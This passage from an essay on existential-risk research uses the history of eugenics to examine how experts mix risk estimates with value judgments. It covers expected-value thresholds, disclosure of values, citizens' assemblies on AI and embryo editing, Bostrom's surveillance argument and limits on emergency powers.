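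Betz is right that careful wording can remove many value judgments. An expert who gives a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 commits to much less than one who says 1 in 1,000. But officials and journalists have to turn cautious statements into something they can use. In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, the philosopher Stephen John replies to Betz that the IPCC doesn't avoid the need to "translate" its claims. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* concludes that Betz's kind of approach can work where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. Fisher's 17 per cent figure didn't meet the second requirement, because the Eugenics Society dropped most of his conditions when it campaigned with the number.

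Betz also doesn't address terms that combine facts with values, such as "existential catastrophe." An expert can estimate the probability of one cautiously without saying whether a billion years of simple farming would count.

A cautious statement can also have drastic consequences. The claim "We cannot rule out that this would kill everyone" may be as certain as "coal burns", but how much people should do about it depends on how they weigh a small chance of an enormous loss.

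### The threshold for acting

Suppose that an action costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. Someone who wants the best result on average should act when

p × L > C.

This is the same as saying that p must be greater than C/L, so C/L is the threshold. If C is 1, the thresholds are:

| Size of the loss (L) | Threshold (C/L) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
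| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) thinks public debate often overlooks this principle. His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put it at about 1 in 100 launches. If losing the shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the threshold for waiting was a risk of 1 in 1,000, so NASA should have waited if the engineers were right and launched if the managers were. The two sides could then share all their values and still disagree, because their estimates of p differed.

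If a possible loss is large enough, the estimate of its probability hardly matters. Cremer and Kemp discuss a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future, which gives an expected 10⁵² people. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 part in 10⁴³ would then be worth as much as saving a billion lives, so almost any evidence, even a rumour, would justify acting. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger says he is a wizard and offers you 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if you just multiply the probability by the reward, you should hand over the wallet.

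Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers that fall below some minimum level of plausibility, though they grant that there are good arguments for acting on expected value however small the probability. Price, writing about AI, fairly replies that experts' estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny, so Pascal's mugging is not relevant there. For other cases, he recommends relying on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and he warns against distrusting experts because their message is unwelcome. In 1925 this advice would have favoured the eugenicists, so Buchanan's worry about excessive deference applies here.

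Two corrections make the rule safer. Price's low bar is for taking a risk seriously, which may only mean paying somebody to study it. The threshold depends on C as well as L, so evidence that justifies a research grant may not justify closing an industry. The action may also cause a catastrophe of its own. If it has a chance p of preventing a loss and a chance q of causing an equal one, the rule becomes

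(p − q) × L > C.

An action makes things worse if it raises the chance of one catastrophe by more than it lowers the chance of another that is equally bad, however bad they are. Suppose that worldwide surveillance would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 but increase the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 2 in 1,000. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction should oppose the surveillance, but someone who thinks it is only a third as bad might support it, because they would count the added danger as equal to a 0.67 in 1,000 chance of extinction.

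### How eugenicists reached a low threshold

Eugenicists made L large by predicting the fall of civilisation, and C small by counting the harm to the people they wanted to sterilise as almost nothing. In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes described sterilisation as one of the "lesser sacrifices, often not felt to be such by those concerned", although nobody at the trial had called Carrie Buck to say what she felt.

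Suppose, with invented numbers, that hereditary decline would be a loss of 1,000 and that a sterilisation programme would prevent it. If the only cost is 1 for the surgery, the programme is worthwhile when the probability of decline is above 0.1 per cent, and even poor evidence will do. If the programme also does 500 worth of harm to the people sterilised, the total rises to 501 and the threshold to 50.1 per cent, even though the evidence about heredity is the same.

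The heads of Virginia's hospitals expected sterilisation to save money, because patients, once sterilised, could leave and support themselves. By their reckoning C was negative, so the policy would have been worthwhile even if there had been no chance of a decline. Better research on heredity could not have changed their minds, but an honest estimate of what patients stood to lose might have.

Counting the harm fairly does not always protect the few people who would suffer it. If L is a million instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.05 per cent, even when the full harm of 500 is counted. Anyone who wants to protect a few people from policies meant to save civilisation, whatever the numbers, therefore needs a limit that does not depend on this calculation.

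### Alexandrova's three rules

Alexandrova sees two main dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may not notice the values in their work, which she calls inattention, or they may apply values that the people they study have good reason to reject, which she calls imposition. As an example of inattention, she mentions a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" She proposes three rules:

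1. *State the value judgments.* Often a sentence will do, such as "In this study we assume that well-being consists in a favourable ratio of positive to negative emotions." Researchers should also acknowledge that there are alternatives.
2. *Check whether disagreements about those values affect the result.* If a finding holds on every serious view, researchers can stop there. But Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives and not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off depends on the measure.
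3. *If they do, consult the people concerned.* Between 2010 and 2012 Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public to comment on its proposed measures of national well-being. It ended up combining happiness and life satisfaction with facts such as life expectancy. Alexandrova would like researchers, scholars of well-being, officials and a sample of the people affected to discuss such choices together.

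The first rule would have done little to stop Harry Laughlin, who published his definition of "socially inadequate" people where legislators could read it before they voted. Alexandrova recognises this problem and adds the other rules to address it. The second would have been harder for eugenicists to follow, because their forecast of decline changed with the meaning of "quality". The third would have been harder still, because a panel that included epileptics, blind people and orphans would probably not have agreed that these groups were socially inadequate.

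Alexandrova says the third rule is expensive and might not work. It is also less suited to existential risk than to well-being, since the people affected include everyone alive and many who don't exist yet. But the first two rules require few resources, and researchers can start following them without anyone's permission.

### Separating the questions

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the study of existential risk into four inquiries. The table applies them to a huge volcanic eruption.

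| Inquiry | A question it might ask |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | How likely is an eruption that ruins harvests and kills a tenth of humanity? |
| Extinction risks | How likely is it that nobody survives? |
| Extinction ethics | How bad would it be if nobody survived, and why? |
| Existential ethics | If the survivors live as foragers for ever, how much has humanity lost? |

Geologists and agricultural scientists can work on the first two questions without agreeing about the other two. A reader who disagrees with a researcher's ethics can still use her estimate of the death toll. Answering the questions separately is clearly better than giving a single probability of "existential catastrophe", which depends on all four answers.

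Experts can't completely separate their risk claims from their value judgments. Cremer and Kemp say that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden, and that people have to return to ethics to judge whether a safety measure is proportionate. Douglas's rat example shows that value judgments can arise even when scientists are only counting tumours.

Alexandrova has a different objection to leaving values to other people. She argues that researchers on well-being make value judgments throughout their work and learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what institutions did to orphans. Similarly, someone who has studied famines may understand better than a philosopher what life after a collapse would be like. But eugenicists claimed this kind of knowledge too. Goddard's field workers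 met hundreds of poor families and thought this qualified them to judge who was defective. Researchers' experience can inform a discussion of values, but doesn't entitle them to settle it.

Value judgments are easier to keep out of a definition of extinction than a definition of well-being, because whether anyone is alive doesn't depend on a theory of the good life. Experts should keep these judgments out of their definitions wherever possible and disclose the ones that remain, such as how much evidence they demanded. *Inductive risk*, a paper on whether Rudner's argument refutes the value-free ideal, similarly defines the ideal as avoiding significant value judgments "as much as possible".

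### Dated predictions and paid critics

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction afterwards, but experts can publish dated predictions about earlier steps. Someone who expects engineered diseases to become more dangerous could predict what a particular laboratory technique will cost in five years. She should also say in advance what result would make her lower her estimate of the danger. Raymond Cattell could test his forecast because he had given a rate of decline. When it failed, others appealed to a hidden genetic loss. They would have done better to raise that possibility beforehand.

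When experts make predictions with dates attached, they can choose easy ones, and an expert who correctly predicts the price of a technique has shown little about whether a disease could kill everyone. But such predictions make it harder to keep repeating a warning for decades without learning anything.

Research institutes could also pay critics to look for mistakes in their work, including mistakes in their value judgments. Alfred Tredgold and Frank Gill looked for mistakes in the Eugenics Society's work without being asked, and their objections helped to get a misleading number removed from its pamphlet. But paid critics need to be independent of the people they criticise. The Colony that wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck paid the lawyer who was supposed to argue against it. Someone outside the institute should therefore choose the critics, their fees shouldn't depend on what they find,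 and the institute should have to publish their report alongside its own.

This matters especially in existential-risk research, where a few rich donors fund much of the work and critics may hope for grants from those donors.

### One warning, rewritten

Here is an invented warning of a familiar kind:

*"Engineered diseases pose a 1 in 1,000 existential risk this century, so preventing them must be a global priority."*

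A reader can't tell what the number measures, whose values it includes or what anyone would have to give up. Under the rules above, the authors might write this instead, again with invented figures:

1. We estimate a 5 per cent chance that an engineered disease will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance that one will kill everyone. The second figure could be ten times too high or too low.
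2. Both estimates are the judgments of twelve specialists, nine of whom trained at the same two institutes.
3. We give no probability for disasters that leave survivors permanently worse off, because people disagree about which futures those are.
4. We considered two policies. Checking all orders for synthetic DNA would reduce both chances by a tenth, but would use money that could save 2 million lives in other ways. Closing every laboratory that studies dangerous viruses would halve both chances, but 40 million people would die for lack of new vaccines and treatments.
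5. We predict that by the end of 2030 at least a quarter of DNA suppliers will fail a test of their checks. If fewer than one in twenty fail, we will lower both estimates.
6. An independent critic thinks the extinction figure is far too high, because isolated communities would survive. We print her report in full.

The experts would then show how their recommendation depends on values. For simplicity, the table assumes a world population of 8 billion and 10¹⁶ future lives.

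| | Only people alive at the time count | Everyone who could ever live counts equally | Nobody may be sacrificed to save others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check DNA orders | Yes: saves 4.8 million lives on average, at a cost of 2 million | Yes: saves about a trillion lives on average | Yes, if the money was not already promised to people in need |
| Close the laboratories | No: saves 24 million lives on average, at a cost of 40 million | Yes: saves about 5 trillion lives on average | Disputed: is withholding a vaccine a way of sacrificing someone? |

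The first policy does well on all three views, so the authors can recommend it without asking readers to accept their ethics. The case for the second depends on which view is right and on the facts. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 100, closing the laboratories would save 60 million lives on average, so even people who count only those alive at the time should support it.

Alexandrova points out that there are too many theories of value for a report of this kind to include them all, so somebody has to choose, and that choice is also a value judgment. She mentions theories on which well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state, and the table has no column for either. But readers can see which columns the table has, and a critic can add another. It would be reasonable to start with views that would change the recommendation and views held by the people who would bear its burdens.

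The new version is also much longer, and a newspaper would probably print only one number from it. That is a good reason to put the extinction estimate in plain words near the top, since, quoted alone, it will mislead people less than a figure for "existential risk" would.

### Would disclosure reduce trust?

Some experts may worry that people will stop listening to them if they admit to having values. Some evidence supports this worry. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott and colleagues (2017) asked people about a scientist who commented on the health risks of BPA, a chemical used in plastics. When the scientist acknowledged values, credibility fell or stayed the same, even among people who shared those values. But Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the experiment and found no evidence that disclosing values reduced trust. Given these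 results, disclosure probably has little effect on trust.

Experts who stay silent about their values may not protect trust either. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that in February 2023, 84 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information. Yet 70 per cent thought that scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. Many people evidently trust what scientists know but doubt their independence, and an expert who says nothing about her values gives them no reason to stop doubting it.

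People should trust experts as much as the evidence warrants. Americans trusted eugenicists too much in the 1920s, and it would have been better if openness about values had made them more suspicious. A more serious problem is that candid experts may lose influence to those who hide the same values. Journals and funders could reduce that disadvantage by requiring all experts to disclose their values.

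John takes a middle position. He argues that Rudner's argument does not apply when scientists address the public, and that there are moral and political reasons to keep such values out of public statements. His position is appealing because an expert speaking to millions can't adopt each listener's view of which mistakes are worst. Experts can address much of this concern by reporting results under several sets of values, so that listeners can find the result that fits their own.

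### Would disclosure become a formality?

Hearings under Virginia's sterilisation law became a formality, and for years the same guardian appeared at every one. Statements about values could become a formality too. If a journal requires one, authors may copy a paragraph saying that they hold a range of ethical views, and readers will learn to skip it.

Experts also can't disclose values they haven't noticed. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, which argues for openness, accepts that values influence scientists subconsciously and that nobody can remove this influence completely. It therefore recommends including scientists from different interest groups on government advisory bodies, where they can point out one another's assumptions. Lancelot Hogben, for example, almost immediately questioned Ronald Fisher's view that society should have more people like those who were already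 successful, which Fisher might never have questioned himself.

A table of results is harder to turn into a formality than a statement of values, because the authors have to redo the calculations under different values and publish even the answers they don't like. Funders could check a sample of reports each year to see whether changing the values ever changed the recommendations. If it never did in a hundred reports, either the policies were unusually uncontroversial or the authors had chosen only values that supported their recommendations.

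## Who should decide on long-term risks, and what limits should bind them?

A table of results under several sets of values can show people why they disagree about closing a laboratory, but somebody still has to decide. Harry Laughlin's model law would have let a State Eugenicist choose whom to bring before a court for sterilisation. Some critics of existential-risk research want the public to make the important decisions instead. But majorities have also made terrible decisions about who may have children, so the limits on their power matter too.

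### The case for public decision

Toby Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. Few people study existential risk, and most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's test for an elite, which is a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Researchers do not make laws, but Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work when he was prime minister, and a report by the UN secretary-general mentions existential risks.

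Researchers with unusual opinions become a problem when they recommend policies whose harms fall on other people, such as closing laboratories that would have produced vaccines. The opinions are not a problem in themselves. People who love birds dominate ornithology, for example, without causing concern.

Cremer and Kemp want the field to recruit people with different beliefs, incomes and professions. They also want its policy recommendations put to deliberative assemblies, and then to a wider pool of citizens, before anyone acts on them. They give two practical reasons for this in addition to fairness.

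One argument for having a varied group decide on long-term risks is that such groups make better decisions. Lu Hong and Scott Page found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave another argument for trusting large groups. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Americans who had learned about the Kallikaks from similar textbooks were probably closer to the second case, and their mistakes were not independent.

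The other reason is that voters restrain decision-makers. Cremer and Kemp think a diverse group of citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. They add that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and that the public has little desire to use nuclear weapons. This argument is persuasive for dangers that threaten the voters themselves, but less reassuring for policies that harm a small group whom most voters fear or never meet.

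### What citizens' assemblies have done

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing artificial intelligence. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those offered to attend all four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 who roughly matched the region in age, sex, education and politics. The weighting helped correct for graduates being more likely to volunteer, but it could not make up for the nine in ten people who never replied.

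The citizens heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues, and drafted 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical practice.

In the questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than had the same level of concern about job losses. Yet none of the 20 proposals deals directly with that danger. The citizens came closest in their preamble, where they called for limits on how far AI systems make decisions on their own. They may have decided that nearer problems mattered more, or the programme may have given them little reason to discuss the distant one.

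The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly and helped pay for it, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. The citizens recommended lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example, and left with a better opinion of AI. They rated the institute's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and people may well like a technology more once they understand it. Even so, an institute should not run an assembly that advises on its own funding.

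Some organisers consult the people most affected instead of a cross-section of the public. In September 2022, 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease met near Cambridge to discuss whether the British government should ever consider legalising the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Such edits would pass to later generations. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) records a vote of 17 to 4 in favour, with 15 recommendations about what should happen first. Jurors wanted editing only where there was no alternative and never for enhancement, and they wanted people to have a real option to refuse it without anyone being left worse off. A minority did not support editing at present because they thought disabled people already faced too much inequality.

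Many of these jurors had conditions that eugenicists would have called defects, and they neither rejected genetic intervention outright nor left its terms to experts. But the vote is a poor guide to what patients in general think, because the organisers recruited extra people who had considered genetic testing of embryos and told the jury to assume that editing would be perfectly accurate. The University of Canberra's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) also found that diversity did not bring equality, and that facilitators had to amplify underrepresented voices. Jurors and expert speakers had modest hopes of influencing policy.

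The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a larger exercise from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. The researchers compared them with control groups, which makes it easier to separate the effect of deliberating from other changes in opinion. National assemblies can't settle global questions, though. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* proposes a worldwide assembly because a practice that one country forbids may move to another. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that a global assembly has since discussed climate and food, alongside local assemblies that communities organised for themselves.

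Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, points out that believing in public deliberation does not settle which questions suit an assembly. Forty people meeting for four days can judge how many deaths from delayed vaccines would be acceptable in exchange for lowering the risk that an engineered disease kills everyone, but they can't work out how large that risk is.

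### Majorities passed eugenic laws

The strongest objection to leaving everything to the public is that elected legislatures passed eugenic laws. Virginia's passed with only two votes against, though Virginia was not much of a democracy. Its poll tax kept most Black people and many poor white people from voting, and Carrie Buck was too young to vote. Sweden is a stronger example, because nearly every adult there could vote when parliament passed the sterilisation law of 1934. People under legal guardianship, who were among the most likely targets, could not. But the people Sweden sterilised were fewer than one in a hundred of its population, too few to win an election even if all of them had been able to vote.

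A citizens' assembly might have made no better decisions about eugenics. In the 1920s its members would probably have heard from Laughlin and Goddard, and few would have known anyone in an institution. Even citizens who distrust the state can overlook the people it is most likely to harm. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) reports on a British panel that discussed a technique for turning fibre-optic cables into vibration sensors. Panellists feared that the state would use it for surveillance and that it would be hard to control afterwards. They did not mention that surveillance can criminalise people from marginalised groups.

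Future people have no vote. If 10¹⁶ people are still to come, there are more than a million of them for every person alive. A legislature can appoint someone to represent them, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner, but that representative has to guess what they would want. Galton also believed he was acting for future inhabitants of the earth. A representative is most justified in defending what almost any future person would need, such as a habitable climate, and least justified in saying what kind of people they should be.

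Responding to some threats may also require speed or secrecy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a blogger who explains how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a means of mass destruction. A government might have only hours or days to act, and explaining the danger to a citizens' assembly could spread the instructions.

Cremer and Kemp reply that governments use emergencies to take powers and then keep them. They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and the secrecy that developed around nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives used more emergency powers, after accounting for the size and severity of each disaster. This may be partly because badly run governments are quicker to use such powers, but the study gives no support to the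 assumption that suspending normal rules saves lives.

A government can sometimes act first and justify it soon afterwards. For example, it could close a laboratory overnight if it had to defend the closure in court within a week. It could also keep the recipe for a weapon secret without hiding the policy it adopted in response.

### Limits on both majorities and experts

A right to refuse surgery is the limit that bears most directly on eugenics. Doctors would need a patient's informed consent, and could operate on someone unable to give it only for that person's own medical benefit. Consent must also be free of bargains like the ones Swedish officials imposed. The embryo jury demanded that people be able to refuse without disadvantage, which would rule out such bargains. This right need not stop a government from fighting an epidemic, since quarantining an infected person for two weeks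 requires no surgery.

People also need a way to enforce their rights. Buck's appeals did her little good because her lawyer sided with her opponents. To mount an independent challenge, a person needs a lawyer the state does not choose or control, enough money to call rival experts, and judges willing to question a legislature's factual claims. But if the person has no right to invoke, even an honest hearing may do no more than apply a bad law accurately.

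The people a policy targets should have a voice before it becomes law, and they should choose who speaks for them. Aylward and McGuire show that after 1931 the Eugenics Society picked the disabled people's accounts that helped its campaign. Existential risks threaten everyone, so it is more useful to ask who a remedy would harm. If a government proposed to close virus laboratories, those people would include patients waiting for treatments and the scientists who would lose their jobs.

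Courts in many countries test whether a restriction on rights is proportionate by asking some version of four questions:

1. Is the aim legitimate?
2. Would the measure help to achieve it?
3. Would a less harmful measure work as well?
4. Do the benefits justify the harm?

Virginia's policy did poorly on the last three parts of the test. If Alfred Tredgold's estimate of one case in twenty held in Virginia, sterilisation could prevent very little. The state could also have released Buck without an operation, or helped her to find work. But a judge who starts from Holmes's assumptions about benefit and sacrifice can find almost anything proportionate. The test therefore needs honest evidence about the harm, preferably from the people who would suffer it.

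Expiry dates are a weaker limit than they seem. Congress set sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen permanent. An expiry date works better if those who want to renew a power have to produce new evidence that it is needed. It would not have helped Carrie Buck, because the law's expiry would not have reversed her sterilization. Governments should therefore try reversible measures first where they can, though someone who fears extinction may reply that failing to prevent it would also be irreversible.

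Diverse funding is meant to keep a few donors from deciding which dangers experts notice. Counting donors is not enough to show that it does, because several donors can support the same outlook, as happened when Harriman, Rockefeller and Carnegie money all went to the Eugenics Record Office. A better check would be whether anyone is paying for research that could embarrass the main funders.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

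These limits are all easier to defend for sterilisation than for mass surveillance, where Bostrom has made the most uncomfortable argument against them. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of humanity or halving the world's output for more than a decade.

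His example is a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physics happened not to work that way, but scientists did not know that in advance. The case for surveillance runs roughly as follows:

1. A future discovery might let one person kill millions with materials that are available everywhere.
2. Among billions of people, a few would do it, and no punishment would deter them.
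3. Since a handful of attacks could be ruinous, police would have to stop almost all of them beforehand.
4. To do that, they would need to watch nearly everybody all the time.
5. Such a system would take years to build, while the warning might be only days.
6. So there is a reason to build it before anyone knows that it is needed.

Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers can question the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that if the tags cost $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He says that if one person could release a disease that would kill billions, a state that refused to control its citizens because of a constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

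He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether governments should, on balance, build the surveillance system. He warns that creating "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it, and suggests designing the system so that it can operate only if several independent parties agree.

The software would need to be very accurate, because real plotters would be rare. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the software caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would miss 80 plotters and flag about 80 million innocent people, roughly 10,000 for each real plotter. Most of the innocent would get only a call from an officer. But Bostrom thinks that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably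 support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Suspicion would very likely fall hardest on groups that the police already distrusted.

Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. That is a real restriction, but Virginia's legislators were nearly unanimous in supporting eugenic legislation.

Critics dispute several steps of this argument. The online essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* questions whether many people want to cause a global catastrophe and whether technology has to keep advancing. Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification as an example of states holding back. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 treaty against hostile uses of weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. They also find little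 evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and point out that the states and companies that would run the surveillance are among those most likely to develop catastrophic technologies.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies before anyone develops them, so that governments could steer research away from the dangerous ones. The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement*, a 2025 call for a charter on technology and human dignity, similarly calls for rethinking the limits of research. Ćirković also fears that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The novel isn't evidence that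 the effect is large, but if surveillance doubled the number of plotters, it would have to be twice as reliable to keep the risk from rising.

Bostrom accepts that narrower measures should probably come first. Governments could screen staff in certain laboratories and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. These measures would affect thousands of people instead of billions, and an independent court could supervise them.

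### Could absolute limits permit a catastrophe?

None of these replies rules out the case that worries Bostrom. If a black ball did appear and only surveillance could stop it, upholding an absolute right to privacy would get people killed. Bostrom expects that even people highly suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary.

It is hard to know when an emergency power is necessary, since eugenicists also believed they faced an emergency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments ask for such a power 1,000 times and only one of the emergencies is real. Acting on a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. An independent review would reject nine in ten false alarms, but would also have a one in ten chance of rejecting the real emergency. The table gives the expected harm under three rules.

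| Rule | Ignoring the real emergency costs 500 | Ignoring it costs 500,000 | As in the previous column, but each use of the power has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an equally bad dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never allow the power | 500 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Allow it after independent review | About 150 | About 50,000 | About 98,000 |
| Allow it on request | 999 | 999 | About 317,000 |

When the possible loss is very large, even a good review looks like a mistake, because it might reject the one true warning. Anyone who exaggerates the danger enough can therefore make every safeguard seem to do more harm than good. The case for review returns in the last column, which includes the harm that the power itself could do. An absolute ban comes out worst in two of the three columns, so people who favour one have to argue that some acts are wrong whatever the total, or that officials would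 abuse any exception far more often than is assumed here.

That argument is strongest for acts that could hardly ever stop a sudden disaster. Nobody has described an emergency that sterilising Carrie Buck would have ended. Even as eugenicists imagined it, hereditary decline would have taken generations, leaving plenty of time for hearings, research and a change of mind. It therefore seems safe to make the right to refuse sterilisation absolute. A temporary exception to privacy or freedom of movement, under outside review, is easier to defend because it might stop an epidemic or an attack.

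### The safeguards in Virginia and in an emergency

The table describes how each safeguard would have worked in Virginia in 1927 and what drawbacks it might have in a real emergency today. The entries in the last two columns are judgments, and a historian or a lawyer could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Safeguard | Did Virginia have it in 1927? | Judgment: would it probably have stopped *Buck v. Bell*? | Judgment: what would it cost in a real emergency? |
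|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by elected representatives | Yes, though many adults could not vote | No; they had approved the law | Days or weeks of delay |
| A citizens' assembly | No | Probably not; it would have heard the same experts | Months of delay, and a risk of leaks |
| Bodily rights and informed consent | No | Yes, unless officials could declare Buck unfit to refuse | Some people would refuse a vaccine or treatment that protects others |
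| Independent legal challenge | On paper only | Probably for Buck herself; perhaps not for the law | Days of delay, unless review comes afterwards |
| A voice for those targeted | No | Perhaps; patients and their families could have contradicted the experts | Delay, and difficulty in finding representatives quickly |
| A proportionality test | Only crudely, in Holmes's talk of sacrifice | Perhaps, if the judges had counted the harm to Buck | Little, if officials make a rough assessment first |
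| An expiry date | No | No, though it might have spared later patients | The power might lapse while the danger remained |
| Reversible measures first | No | Yes; it would have ruled out surgery as a first step | Severe, if only an irreversible measure would work in time |
| Diverse funding for experts | No | Probably not; most leading American geneticists agreed anyway | Almost nothing, if it is in place beforehand |
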